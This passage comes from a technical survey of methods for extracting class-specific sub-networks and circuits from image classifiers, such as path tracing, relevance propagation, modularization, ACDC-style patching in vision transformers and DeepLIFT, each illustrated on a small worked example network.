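c = a · ∫ (∂y/∂a at t times the layer's activations) dt, for t from 0 to 1.

Integrated gradients averages the gradient while all activations in the layer grow together from 0 to their actual values. Khakzar and colleagues compute it in 50 steps. It approximates the Shapley value from game theory, which is here the average change in the class output y from adding the neuron to each possible combination of the other neurons in its layer. A layer of N neurons has 2^(N−1) such combinations, so computing the exact value is infeasible for a large layer.

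Both formulas multiply by the neuron's own activation, so an inactive neuron scores zero whatever its gradient is. Its exact Shapley value is also zero, because adding it to any combination replaces a 0 with a 0 and changes nothing.

In a ReLU network without biases, the extra 49 steps would add nothing. Scaling a layer's activations by the same positive factor can't turn any later ReLU on or off, so the gradient is the same at every step and the two scores agree except for the sign. With biases, the scores can also differ in size. Suppose b1 in the small network had a bias of −1, so that b1 = ReLU(a1 + a2 − 1). At (1, 1), b1 and the logit A would both equal 1. Activation times gradient would give a1 and a2 a score of 1 each, which adds up to twice the logit. Integrated gradients would give them 0.5 each, which adds up to the logit, because b1 switches on only at the halfway point as the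 two activations grow from 0 to 1.

This property, called completeness, holds in every layer, so a layer's scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the output with that whole layer set to 0. Khakzar and colleagues rely on it to rank the neurons of all layers in a single list. Because a layer with millions of neurons divides roughly the same total as a layer with a few thousand, this ranking tends to favour the smaller layers near the output. The paths from the two scores also agree better in the later layers than in the earlier ones.

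To check the selected neurons, Khakzar and colleagues fixed all the others at their actual values and computed the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. Because every selected neuron is active, the resulting network is exactly linear in a small region around the image, which keeps the gradient stable there. Its output on the image matches the full model's for any selection of neurons, so the match is not evidence that the selection is good. They then removed pixels in order of gradient, smallest first, and measured how much the full ResNet-50's output changed on ImageNet images. The summary figure, for which lower is better, was 0.010 when either score was used to select neurons, compared with 0.043 and 0.041 when the same two scores were applied directly to pixels.

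So the selected neurons lead back to pixels that matter. But Grad-CAM, a common method, scored 0.009 using only the last convolutional layer. The test therefore supports the choice of neurons near the output more than the rest of the path.

### Dividing the logit layer by layer

A third method is layer-wise relevance propagation. It divides the class logit among the neurons of the last hidden layer, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons below it, and so on down to the pixels. The shares, called relevance, add up to the logit in every layer. Under the simplest rule, each neuron's share is proportional to its weight times its activation. In the small network at (1, 1), this rule assigns 2 to b1, 0 to b2, and 1 each to a1 and a2, the same numbers as activation times gradient.

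In *NPC*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) use relevance to define a "critical decision path". In each layer, they sort the neurons by relevance and keep the top ones, all with positive relevance, until their total relevance exceeds a fraction α of the logit. Since they compare every layer with the logit itself, the losses don't multiply across layers as they do in the effective path. But because they select each layer's neurons separately, a neuron can enter the path because of relevance it received from neurons outside the path.

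Xie and colleagues tested these paths by setting neurons to zero, either those on the path or all the others, and counting how often the prediction changed. The ImageNet network in this experiment distinguishes only ten classes, with an accuracy of 76.8%.

| Network | α | Average share kept per layer | Predictions changed without the path | Predictions changed without the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
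| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.7 | 10.2% | 100% | 12.1% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 17.9% | 100% | 0.1% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 0.7 | 41.1% | 99.3% | 12.5% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 0.9 | 65.9% | 99.9% | 13.2% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.0 | 98.8% | 99.8% | 0.2% |

On CIFAR-10, keeping about 18% of the neurons in each layer is enough to preserve nearly every prediction. On the larger ImageNet photographs, keeping two thirds of the neurons still changes about one prediction in eight, and only a path that includes almost the whole network is reliable. The near-total failures without the path are less informative, because removing the most relevant neurons from every layer at once would probably break the network even if the ranking were only roughly right.

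To control for the number of neurons removed, Xie and colleagues split each path into five equal groups by relevance and removed one group at a time. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, removing the most relevant fifth changed 97.9% of predictions and removing the least relevant fifth changed 22.6%. On ImageNet the figures were 73.2% and 6.2%. For a smaller convolutional network on CIFAR-10, they were only 9.1% and 0.6%, even though removing its whole path changed every prediction. Relevance ranks the neurons sensibly in all three cases, but the effect of removing the most relevant ones varies widely between networks.

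### Merging image paths into a class path

To get from images to a class, *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* takes the union of the effective paths of all training images that belong to the class and that the network classifies correctly. A union can only grow. If a connection is on the path of a proportion p of the images, and the images are independent, the chance that it ends up in the union of n images is

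1 − (1 − p)^n.

A connection that only one image in a thousand uses has a 63% chance of being in the union after 1,000 images and a 99.3% chance after 5,000, the number of training images per class in CIFAR-10. A large union therefore contains nearly every connection that unusual images used. According to the paper, a class path is so much larger than an image path that the usual measure of overlap between them would be close to zero.

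In the small network at θ = 0.5, for example, the inputs (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1) each have a path of three connections, and the two paths share only b1 → A. The union of the paths has five connections and describes the class better than either path alone, but neither input uses all five.

Xie and colleagues discard rarely used neurons by keeping only those that appear in more than a fraction β of the paths. This can remove too much. In the example above, a1 and a2 each appear in half of the paths, so any β of 0.5 or more removes both and leaves b1 without input.

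Something similar seems to happen in a real network. Xie and colleagues built one path per class, with β = 0.9, for a small convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits. When they set everything outside the class path to zero, 59.8% of predictions changed. They then sorted each class's image paths into seven clusters and built a path for each cluster. The cluster paths were only slightly larger, but using them changed just 9.5% of predictions. One digit can have several common forms, and a class-wide threshold drops neurons that matter for only one of them.

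The ImageNet results look suspiciously better. A single path per class with β = 0.9 kept 17.7% of the neurons, and removing the rest changed only 1.7% of predictions. The paths made for individual images kept 41.1%, and removing the rest changed 12.5%. A smaller sub-network that serves a whole class working better than one fitted to each image would be surprising. A likely explanation is that the class path predicts its class for almost any input. As with the cat circuit, the test couldn't reveal this because it used only images that the full model assigns to that class.

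### Running a class sub-network as a separate classifier

A better test runs the class sub-network on images of every class and checks whether it accepts images of its own class and rejects the rest. Yu, Qin and Chen (2018) ran this test on VGG-16 and CIFAR-10 in *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They scored each channel by its average activation on images of the class, multiplied by the total size of the gradient of the class logit with respect to the channel's output. They kept the top 10% of channels (52 of 512) in each of the last six convolutional layers. They left the lower layers whole because these detect colours and edges that all classes share. They also set the output layer's biases to zero and did no retraining.

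On average, the ten sub-networks accepted 98.6% of the images of their own class and wrongly accepted 11.0% of the others. Acceptance was lowest for cats, at 95%, and the false positive rate ranged from 9.1% for dogs to 12.6% for cars. Keeping fewer than 10% of the channels made accuracy collapse.

A false positive rate of 11% matters because nine tenths of the images belong to other classes. In a set of 10,000 images with 1,000 from each class, an average sub-network would accept 986 images of its own class and about 990 of the others, so about half of the images accepted by the "bird" sub-network would not be birds. Still, a few dozen channels per layer, chosen without any search, are enough to reject 89% of the images from other classes.

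Pan and Rajan (2020), in *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, come to the problem from software engineering. They want to split a trained network into one module per class, so that a programmer can remove, replace or recombine classes without retraining. They worked with 16 small fully connected networks for images of digits, letters, Japanese characters and clothing. To build a module, they

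1. run images of the class through the network and cut the connections of neurons that are inactive on them;
2. run images of the other classes and restore connections that are active on those;
3. merge the nine other outputs into a single "not this class" output, whose weights are the averages of theirs.

The second step is essential because, as Pan and Rajan point out, after the first step alone the module predicts its class whatever the input is. The third step changes some weights, so the result is not strictly a sub-network.

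To classify an image, they run all ten modules side by side. If exactly one module accepts the image, they use that module's class; otherwise they use the class of the most confident module. This composed accuracy was on average only 0.01 percentage points below that of the original networks, and 9 of the 16 lost nothing. But two of the digit networks lost 1.6 and 2.1 points, and one of the letter networks gained 3.5. For someone who wants to understand the original network, a gain of that size is as much a problem as a loss, because it means the modules classify some images differently.

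The vote also makes high accuracy easier to reach. A module's confidence depends on how far its class's logit is above the average of the others, so ten copies of the network with no connections cut would always vote for the original prediction. A module can also accept many images of other classes without causing an error, as long as the correct module is more confident. When Pan and Rajan used only two modules, to tell shirts from T-shirts, accuracy was 52.4%, barely better than guessing, while a network trained on just those two classes reached 84.7%. For most other pairs of clothes, the modules did about as well as a new network.

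Convolutional networks lose more accuracy when they are split. *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (Pan and Rajan, 2021) splits nine ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class version of ImageNet. Used together, the modules lost 1.77 points of top-1 accuracy on average and 6.7 points in the worst case. In the first step, the method removes a neuron only if it is inactive on every image of the observed class, so each module starts with every neuron that is active on at least one of those images, and it remains large. The modules' average similarity to the full network was 0.63, where 1 means identical.

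*DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (Ngo, Hassan and colleagues, 2024) compared two newer methods on an ordinarily trained VGG-16. GradSplitter uses gradients to search for the convolutional filters each class needs, and INCITE alters groups of neurons to estimate their contributions. Ngo and colleagues recombined the modules into classifiers for various numbers of classes and averaged the results.

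| | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Share of weights per module, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 95.2% | 78.2% | 100% |
| GradSplitter | 94.7% | 47.3% | 58.7% |
| INCITE | 73.8% | 39% | 52.0% |

With ten classes, a module can match the full model if it keeps more than half the weights, but with a hundred classes neither method comes close to matching it. Ngo and colleagues avoid the problem by training the network from the start to use different neurons for different classes. On CIFAR-10, their modules contain 2.7% of the weights and reach 94.5% accuracy. This shows that small, accurate class sub-networks can exist, but not that ordinary training produces them.

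### Connections that work by suppression

Many of these failures have the same cause. A class wins partly because some connections lower the logits of competing classes, and a method that looks for what contributes to the class's own logit tends to miss those connections.

At the input (1, 0.4), the small network has b1 = 1.4 and b2 = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and class A wins by 1.8 to 1.5. With θ = 1, the strictest setting, the effective path includes both b1 and b2. To account for the 0.2 in b2, the method takes the largest product, the 1 from a1, and stops before reaching the −0.8 from a2. The path thus keeps every neuron and every connection that leads to A except a2 → b2. Without that connection, b2 rises from 0.2 to 1 and A from 1.8 to 3.4. If b1 and b2 also keep their connections to B, B's logit rises from 1.5 to 4.7, and B wins.

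Raising θ doesn't help, because the positive products alone sum to at least the neuron's full value unless a positive bias supplies part of it. Xie and colleagues' rule excludes negative relevance by definition, so it leaves out a2, whose relevance here is −1.2. Integrated gradients also gives a2 −1.2 and ranks it last. Activation times gradient does better because it ignores the sign, so a2 scores 1.2 and ranks behind a1 and b1 but ahead of b2.

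Even that score misses the effect of completely suppressing a neuron. At (1, 1), a2 holds b2 at exactly zero. The gradient through an inactive neuron is zero, so a2 gets credit only for what it adds to b1. Its signed product of 1 suggests that removing a2 would lower A from 2 to 1, but removing it raises A to 3, and the prediction still flips to B. These methods give every inactive neuron a score of zero, which excludes irrelevant neurons but also hides why a neuron is inactive.

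The same limitation probably explains some of Yu and colleagues' false positives. Suppose a channel detects the cargo bed of a truck and lowers the car logit. Its average activation on pictures of cars is low, so the method drops it from the car sub-network. Without that channel, the sub-network still works on pictures of cars but can mistake a truck for a car.

Composed accuracy can depend heavily on connections that a class's own images don't use. In one variant of their experiments, Pan and Rajan reversed the order of the first two steps, so that the step based on the class's own images could cut connections that the step based on other classes had just restored. Average composed accuracy over the 16 networks fell to 22.9%, and in 7 of them it was about 10%, no better than guessing. The experiment doesn't separate the lost connections that would have lowered the class's own output from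 those that would have raised the outputs of other classes.

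## Swapping activations to find class circuits in vision transformers

Changing the value on one connection and rerunning the rest of the network can reveal the suppressing connections that tracing misses. Suppose the small network receives the input (1, 1), but the connection from a2 to b2 carries the value it would have for the input (1, 0), while the connection from a2 to b1 keeps its value for (1, 1). Then b2 switches on, and class B wins by 5 to 4.

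This is patching applied to a single connection. Researchers developed it on language models, and Žukowska et al. applied it to vision transformers in a method called Visual Circuit Discovery (Vi-CD).

### Connections in a shared stream

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. Every layer then has two blocks. The attention block consists of several heads, which move information between patches. The MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron) is a small ordinary network that processes each patch by itself. Neither block replaces the numbers it receives. Each adds its output to them, and the running total is called the residual stream:

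stream after a layer = stream before it + outputs of its attention heads + output of its MLP block.

The input to any component is therefore the sum of the embedded image and the outputs of all earlier components. Each term in the sum counts as a connection from one sender to one receiver, even if several layers lie between them. To patch a connection, an experimenter changes one term in one receiver's input, while every other receiver still gets the sender's original output.

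The common ViT-B model has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, a language model with the same numbers of layers and heads. In Vi-CD, Žukowska et al. shrink the graph by giving all the heads in a block one shared input, while each head keeps its own outgoing connections. Counted the same way, this leaves 2,041 connections. Because the heads in a block share an input, Vi-CD can't show which of them uses a given signal.

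Testing connections is much stricter than testing components. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted sets of connections for a copying task from five language models. One test kept only the chosen connections, and the other kept every outgoing connection of the components where those connections start. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher in the second test.

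### Testing one connection at a time

For one class, Vi-CD works as follows:

1. Take 128 images of the class that the full model classifies correctly.
2. Pair each image with a corrupted copy, in which the object is gone and a plausible background fills the gap. The copies come from ForAug, a dataset of ImageNet pictures edited in this way.
3. Run the model on the corrupted copies and store the output of every component.
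4. Start with all connections in place and work back from the logits to the input. At each connection, swap in the stored value and measure the change in the target logit difference, a number for how clearly the model favours the class.
5. If the change is below a threshold, remove the connection, which means leaving the stored value in place for the rest of the search. Otherwise put the original value back.
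6. At the end, measure how often the remaining sub-network still predicts the class.

Steps 4 and 5 follow ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. ACDC normally compares all of the model's output probabilities rather than a logit difference. On the task of completing a date range with a later year, it kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

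During the search, the input to a component v is

Σ [ i(u, v) · r(u, x) + (1 − i(u, v)) · r(u, x′) ], summed over all senders u,

where i(u, v) is 1 for a connection that is still in the sub-network and 0 for one that is not, r(u, x) is the sender's output on the image, and r(u, x′) is its output on the corrupted copy. Hanna and colleagues, who use the same formula, add an important detail in a footnote. The model has to recompute r(u, x) in every run, because the sender's own inputs may already include swapped values. If the kept connections carried values stored from an undisturbed run, only the connections into the logits could affect the output, and the search would remove all the others.

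The small network shows what the search selects. Let x2 stand for the object and x1 for the background, so that the image is (1, 1) and the corrupted copy is (1, 0). The logit difference A − B is 1 on the image and −1.5 on the copy. Swapping the four middle connections one at a time gives:

| Connection | Value on the image | Value on the corrupted copy | A − B after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 → b1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
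| a1 → b2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a2 → b1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| a2 → b2 | −2 | 0 | −1 |

A threshold of 0.1, for example, keeps both connections from a2 and removes both from a1. The suppressing connection a2 → b2, which the effective path left out, has the largest effect.

Swapping in real activations also keeps the residual stream at about its usual size. This avoids the problem Zhang had to guard against when learning masks, where LayerNorm enlarges activations that have shrunk.

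Žukowska et al. define a class circuit as a combination of three things: a varied set of images that the model correctly assigns to the class, a measure of performance M, and a set of connections C that is faithful on those images. Faithful here means

M(all connections) − M(C) ≤ ε

for some small tolerance ε. The condition has only one side, so a sub-network that classifies the images better than the full model also passes. To keep the search from simply optimising its own test, they select connections by logit difference and test the result by accuracy.

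They also set the threshold separately for each class, so that the sub-network keeps more than 80% of the full model's performance. On ViT-B, the thresholds range from 0.016 for the miniature poodle to 0.072 for the garbage truck. Two class circuits may therefore differ in size partly because their thresholds differ.

### Estimating the effects from gradients

Vi-CD has to run the model at least once for every connection, which means at least 2,041 runs over 128 images for a single ViT-B class. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, estimates all the effects at once. As Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) describe in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, it takes one run on the original input, one on the corrupted input, and one backward pass to compute gradients. The estimate for the connection from u to v is

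[r(u, x′) − r(u, x)] · (gradient of the output measure with respect to the input of v).

This estimate is the change in the connection's value times the output's slope at the original input, so it is exact only if the output changes linearly with that value. On a small language model, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates were only weakly related to the effects of real patching (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large.

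EAP does worst when the slope is zero. In the small network, swapping a2 → b2 changes the value by 2 and lowers A − B by 2. But b2 is inactive at (1, 1), so the slope there is zero and EAP gives the connection a score of 0, missing its effect as tracing does.

Hanna and colleagues reduce this problem with integrated gradients, in a variant called EAP-IG. They replace the slope at the original input with the average slope over m inputs between the corrupted and the original one:

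(1/m) · Σ gradient at x′ + (k/m)·(x − x′), for k from 1 to m.

With m = 5, the inputs for the small network are (1, 0.2), (1, 0.4), (1, 0.6), (1, 0.8) and (1, 1). The neuron b2 is active at the first two, where the slope of A − B is −2, and inactive at the others. The average slope is −0.8, so the estimated effect is −1.6, fairly close to the true −2. Hanna and colleagues chose five steps, so EAP-IG takes about five times as much compute as EAP, but still far less than testing every connection.

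Both shortcuts also score every connection in an intact network, a weakness that a better estimate doesn't fix. If two connections back each other up, swapping either one alone has no effect, so the shortcuts may give both low scores and remove them. Vi-CD removes the first connection before testing the second, so swapping the second has a large effect.

### Accuracy on ViT-B and OpenCLIP

Žukowska et al. compared Vi-CD with EAP, with EAP-IG at 3, 5 and 10 steps, and with random removal, all on the same reduced graph. They used two models, a ViT-B trained on ImageNet and OpenCLIP, which was trained to match images with captions and classifies an image by comparing it with the class names.

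On ViT-B, Vi-CD reached nearly full accuracy with about 200 connections, less than 10% of the total. EAP-IG needed roughly ten times as many for comparable accuracy, so if Vi-CD kept 5% or 8% of the connections, EAP-IG would have to keep about 50% or 80%. Adding integration steps made little difference to EAP-IG. EAP did little better than random removal. The methods ranked in the same order on OpenCLIP, where the accuracy of EAP and EAP-IG stayed low until they kept a much larger share of the connections than Vi-CD.

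Bayat Makou and colleagues note that a version of EAP-IG has the best average score on MIB, a benchmark for such methods in language models, so it is not a weak baseline. The gap between EAP-IG and Vi-CD probably comes more from Vi-CD's step-by-step removal than from its exact measurements. Hanna and colleagues built sub-networks for GPT-2 small from exact effects, measured one connection at a time in the intact model. On two of their six tasks, these sub-networks had no clear advantage over EAP-IG's, and on a third they were less faithful than those from the best EAP-IG version. In the comparison on images, Žukowska et al. also scored connections differently, using the target logit for the shortcut methods and the target logit difference for Vi-CD.

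Syed and colleagues found EAP better than ACDC on two of three language tasks, but they measured how well each method recovered circuits that people had found earlier, not whether the sub-networks worked. Their finding therefore doesn't necessarily contradict EAP's near-random result. A sub-network can contain most of the right connections and still fail because one is missing. On a grammar task, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP underrated the connection from the input to the first MLP block, which is essential for that task. Many of the heads EAP chose had no incoming connection, and after Hanna and colleagues removed such dead ends, nothing was left of EAP's sub-networks of 100 and 200 connections.

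Syed and colleagues suggest running EAP first, then ACDC on the remaining connections, which beat EAP alone on one of their tasks. This would be risky on ViT-B, because a near-random first filter would discard important connections before ACDC could test them.

The accuracy figures for Vi-CD cover only images of the target class, a weakness shared by the test of the cat circuit. An OpenCLIP experiment in which Žukowska et al. merged the sub-networks of two classes offers some reassurance. The merged sub-network could distinguish images of the two classes without further training, which it could not have done if each part simply favoured its own class. However, the experiment used Imagenette, whose ten ImageNet classes are easy to tell apart. It is also unclear how many classes the main comparison covers. According to the text, it covers every ImageNet class, but the appendix gives thresholds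 for only 20.

### What the corrupted image decides

In the small network at (1, 1), x1 supplies half of the logit A. The search still removes every connection that carries only x1, because x1 has the same value in both runs and swapping it changes nothing. Vi-CD also drops connections that respond to the background of a photograph, such as the water behind a fish, because they carry nearly the same values with and without the fish. It drops them however much they add to the logit.

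Žukowska et al. intend this, because they want circuits for the object and not for its usual surroundings. But it changes what "under 10% of the connections" means, because the remaining connections still carry values from the corrupted copy, including everything the model computed from the background. The sub-network carries the difference the object makes, and it may not be able to classify the image by itself.

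This also means that Vi-CD can miss a shortcut. Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, mention the known case of a classifier that took huskies for wolves because of snow in the picture. To find the connections behind such a mistake, an experimenter would need the opposite pair, with the animal left in place and the snow replaced. In the small network, this means using (0, 1) as the corrupted copy. The search then keeps x1 → a1 → b1 and the connections from b1 to the logits, and removes everything that carries x2. This sub-network and the earlier one explain the same prediction on the same input, but they share only the connections from b1 to the logits. (Writing can play the part of the object too, which is how Žukowska et al. find circuits for misleading text in images.)

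Results on language models also depend on the replacement values. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers whose weights implement a known program. It did poorly with values from other inputs but recovered the correct circuits perfectly with zeros, although zeros are usually the cruder choice. Miller and colleagues measured the faithfulness of one published circuit with different replacements. Faithfulness was lower with values from other individual prompts than with averages over many prompts, and it rose as more prompts were averaged. Li and Subramani also list adding noise to the input and using the constant that reduces the model's performance least. Each method defines the absence of a signal differently, so a circuit has a clear meaning only when its replacement values are specified.

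### Selecting neurons and concepts

Some methods for vision models select neurons or channels and need no corrupted copies. Rajaram and colleagues start from a few example images that share a concept. For a channel m and a channel n in the next layer, they compute

|a(m)| · (gradient of the size of n's response with respect to a(m)),

where a(m) is the activation of m, and average the result over the examples. They choose the k channels in the first layer with the strongest links to the next, then the k channels in each later layer with the strongest links to those already chosen. After that they sweep back and forth through the layers until the selection stops changing.

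They tried this on InceptionV1, a convolutional network in which earlier researchers had found a car circuit by inspecting the weights. That circuit consists of a car detector and three channels below it, for wheels, windows and car bodies. With 100 pictures of cars and k = 5, the method found all four, along with other channels that respond to cars.

In a harder test, Rajaram and colleagues used images whose parts were known in advance. They placed pictures of two objects, such as a tabby cat and pajamas, side by side on a plain background and trained the network to recognise 20 such pairs drawn from ten objects. They then extracted a sub-network for each object and cut the links between that sub-network's first two layers. Accuracy fell sharply on pairs that included the object and rose slightly on the others. After they cut the sports car sub-network, the model given a picture of a sports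 car and a loafer spread its probability about evenly over all the pairs with a loafer. Cutting randomly chosen channels, or those with the largest weights, had almost no effect. The method can therefore find a reusable part when the classes are built from such parts, but ordinary ImageNet classes may not be built this way.

Vi-CD removes whatever the image and its copy have in common, such as the background. The method of Rajaram and colleagues uses examples instead of pairs and keeps whatever the examples share, so if most of the car pictures show a road, channels for roads may enter the car circuit. The method also must keep the same number of channels, k, in every layer, which Rajaram and colleagues name as its main limitation.

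Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, choose one MLP neuron per layer, starting from the first layer and adding the neuron that most increases a joint score for the whole path. To compute the score, they raise all the chosen neurons together from 0 to their actual values, add up the gradients of the correct class's probability, and multiply the total by the sum of the neurons' values. Each neuron's value therefore multiplies the other neurons' gradients as well as its own, so, unlike in ordinary integrated gradients, the score doesn't equal the change in the output. On one model the average score is 1.0086, although a probability can change by at most 1.

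The interventions are easier to interpret. For each image, they set the neurons on its path to zero or doubled them:

| Model | Change in accuracy, neurons at zero | Change in accuracy, neurons doubled |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | −2.40% | +2.04% |
| ViT-B-32 | −3.81% | +3.06% |
| ViT-L-32 | −5.28% | +5.02% |
| MAE-B-16 | −26.50% | +7.28% |

The first three models learned from labelled images throughout, while MAE-B-16 first learned to fill in missing patches. For the first three, the path matters a good deal for its size, only 12 of about 37,000 neurons in a ViT-B, but nearly all predictions stay the same without it. The gains from doubling are less impressive than they look because the search uses the correct label to pick neurons that raise the probability of the correct class. Strengthening those neurons can be expected to correct some mistakes.

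In another experiment, the same researchers kept the neurons that appeared most often on a class's paths and set random fractions of the others to zero. Accuracy on new images held up well and was highest with only five protected neurons per layer. They conclude that most neurons are redundant. But protecting more neurons made accuracy worse, which is odd if the model depends on those neurons. Since the protected neurons come from paths for the class itself, they may bias the model towards that class whatever the image shows.

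Vi-CD and neuron paths give one sub-network per class or image. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) extracts many from a single image, one for each concept the network detects in it. The method starts from every neuron whose activation on the image is in the top 1% of that neuron's activations across the dataset. From each starting neuron, it follows links to the next layer and keeps those that pass two tests. Setting the lower neuron to zero must clearly reduce the upper neuron's activation, and the sets of images that most activate each neuron must overlap more than average. The second test is meant to exclude links between neurons that depend on each other but respond to unrelated things.

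The method found 17 circuits for a picture of a scoreboard, including one for flags, one for a clock and one for the sky behind the board. It keeps the background that Vi-CD leaves out, but as a separate circuit that a user can inspect or ignore. In a study with 33 people, the circuits scored 3.65 out of 5 for relevance to the image. Kwon and colleagues suspect that the background circuits lowered the score.

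To test whether the circuits matter to the prediction, they removed all the neurons in an image's circuits from four convolutional networks and averaged the results over 100 images. The mean logit fell from 18.2 to 9.6, compared with 15.9 when they removed the same number of random neurons and 16.6 when they removed neurons from outside the circuits. Removing the circuits lowered the logit much more than random removal did in ResNet-50 (6.4 against 15.7), but only a little more in MobileNetV3 (13.0 against 15.0). Because they removed all of an image's circuits together, these results don't show that each circuit carries the concept its pictures suggest.

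Kwon and colleagues count only decreases in the upper neuron, so their test for a link also excludes suppression. The link from a2 to b2 in the small network would therefore score zero.

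## Following a changed input feature forward through the network

A sub-network extracted from one image shows which connections supported the prediction on that image. When a pixel gets darker, or someone sticks a written label on an object, the effect may travel through other connections. In the small network, for example, the link from a2 to b2 adds nothing to the logits at the input (1, 1), so most tracing methods leave it out, but it matters as soon as x2 changes. To follow the effect of a change, an experimenter can run the full network on both versions of the image and subtract the activations layer by layer.

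### From one layer to the next

Let Δa(k) be the activation of neuron k on the changed input minus its activation on the original. The bias of a neuron in the next layer is the same in both runs and cancels, so the neuron's total z changes by

Δz = Σ w(k) · Δa(k), summed over the neurons k below it.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses this rule in DeepLIFT, a method that explains an output by comparing it with the output on a reference input.

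ReLU passes Δz on in full if the neuron is active in both runs and passes on nothing if it is inactive in both. If the neuron switches on, its output rises from 0 to the new total z′. If it switches off, its output falls from z to 0. One formula covers all four cases:

change in output = s · Δz + r,

where s is 1 if the neuron was active on the original input and 0 if not. The correction r equals the size of z′ if the neuron switched and 0 otherwise. For example, if a neuron's total falls from 2 to −3, then s · Δz is −5. But the output can fall only by 2, and r = 3 makes up the difference.

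Repeating this through all the layers splits the effect on a logit into two parts. The first is the linear part, which is the only part a gradient gives. It multiplies the change at the start of each path that was active on the original input by the weights along that path. The second part is the corrections, each carried up to the logit through the neurons above it that were active on the original input.

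That part is exact as long as no neuron switches on or off. According to *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025), inputs with the same pattern of active neurons follow the same computational path, on which the network acts as a linear function plus a constant. *Regime Change Hypothesis* (2026) shows that a small enough change to the input leaves this pattern the same. In a network with millions of neurons, however, some neurons always have totals close to zero, and a visible change will probably switch many neurons.

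### Lowering x2 from 1 to 0.2

In the small network, with x1 fixed at 1, the change travels as follows:

1. a2 falls by 0.8, and a1 stays the same.
2. The total for b1 falls by 0.8, from 2 to 1.2, so b1 stays active.
3. The total for b2 rises by 1.6, because −2 · −0.8 = 1.6. It goes from −1 to 0.6, so b2 switches on with a correction of 0.6.
4. A changes by −0.8 + 2 · 0.6 = +0.4, and B changes by 0.5 · −0.8 + 4 · 0.6 = +2.0.

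The sub-network that supported A consists of a1, a2 and b1. Run alone on the changed input, it gives a different answer from the full network:

| | A | B | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network, x2 = 1 | 2 | 1 | A |
| a1, a2 and b1 alone, x2 = 1 | 2 | 1 | A |
| a1, a2 and b1 alone, x2 = 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | A |
| Full network, x2 = 0.2 | 2.4 | 3.0 | B |

This sub-network fully accounts for both original logits, but it omits the neuron through which the changed feature has its decisive effect, because that neuron contributed nothing to the original scores. It therefore predicts that A falls by 0.8, when A actually rises by 0.4, and fails to predict the new winning class.

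A milder test would not have exposed the problem. The total for b2 is 1 − 2·x2, which stays at or below zero until x2 drops below 0.5, and down to that point the sub-network and the full network agree exactly. Below 0.5, lowering x2 by another 0.1 raises A by 0.3 and B by 0.75, and B overtakes A at x2 = 1/3. An experimenter who lowered x2 only to 0.6 would therefore conclude that the sub-network explains the change. (A later section covers guarantees over a whole range of inputs.)

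### Splitting the change into inside and outside

To assign the change to paths, DeepLIFT replaces the on-off switch s with a ratio, the change in a neuron's output divided by the change in its total. For b2 this is 0.6/1.6 = 0.375. Multiplying the weights and ratios along a path gives that path's share of the change, and the shares of all paths add up to the full change, as *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains. DeepLIFT measures the change from a reference, which is usually a neutral input such as a black image but can also be the original image. *A Differential Geometric View and Explainability of GNN on Evolving Graphs* (2024) does something similar for networks that process graphs, using an earlier state of the graph as the reference.

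A path lies inside the class sub-network if all its neurons do. Since only x2 has changed, only two paths to each logit matter:

| Path from x2 | Change in A | Change in B |
|---|---|---|
| through a2 and b1 (inside) | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| through a2 and b2 (outside) | +1.2 | +2.4 |
| Total | +0.4 | +2.0 |

The same sums are easy to compute in a large network. One backward pass with the ratios gives the total, and a second pass restricted to the sub-network gives the part inside it. Subtracting that part from the total gives the rest.

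A simpler split considers only which neurons in the last hidden layer belong to the sub-network. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) restricts DeepLIFT scores to a chosen set of units in this way. The restriction works because the logits are linear in that layer, but it counts a change as inside the sub-network even if the change entered from elsewhere. For example, the effective path with θ = 0.5 keeps only a1 and b1. Lowering x2 reduces b1 through a2, which is not on that path. The last-layer split attributes −0.8 of the change in A to the path, whereas the path split attributes none of it. If a1 and b1 were run alone, they would not react to x2, so the path split describes the sub-network better.

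Neither split gives x1 any share, because x1 did not change. But b2's new output of 0.6 is made up of 1 from x1 and −0.4 from x2. In the path formula from the first section, the path from x1 through b2 to A goes from 0 to 2, and the path from x2 through b2 to A goes from 0 to −0.8, which add up to the same +1.2. The change in x2 switched b2 on, and x1 supplied the positive part of its output. If x1 had been 0, lowering x2 would never have switched b2 on.

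Dividing credit among features is harder when several change at once. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a network that computes the smaller of two inputs. With a reference of (0, 0), the ratio rule assigns the whole output to the smaller input, although both matter. They propose a second rule that treats increases and decreases separately.

### Support by suppression

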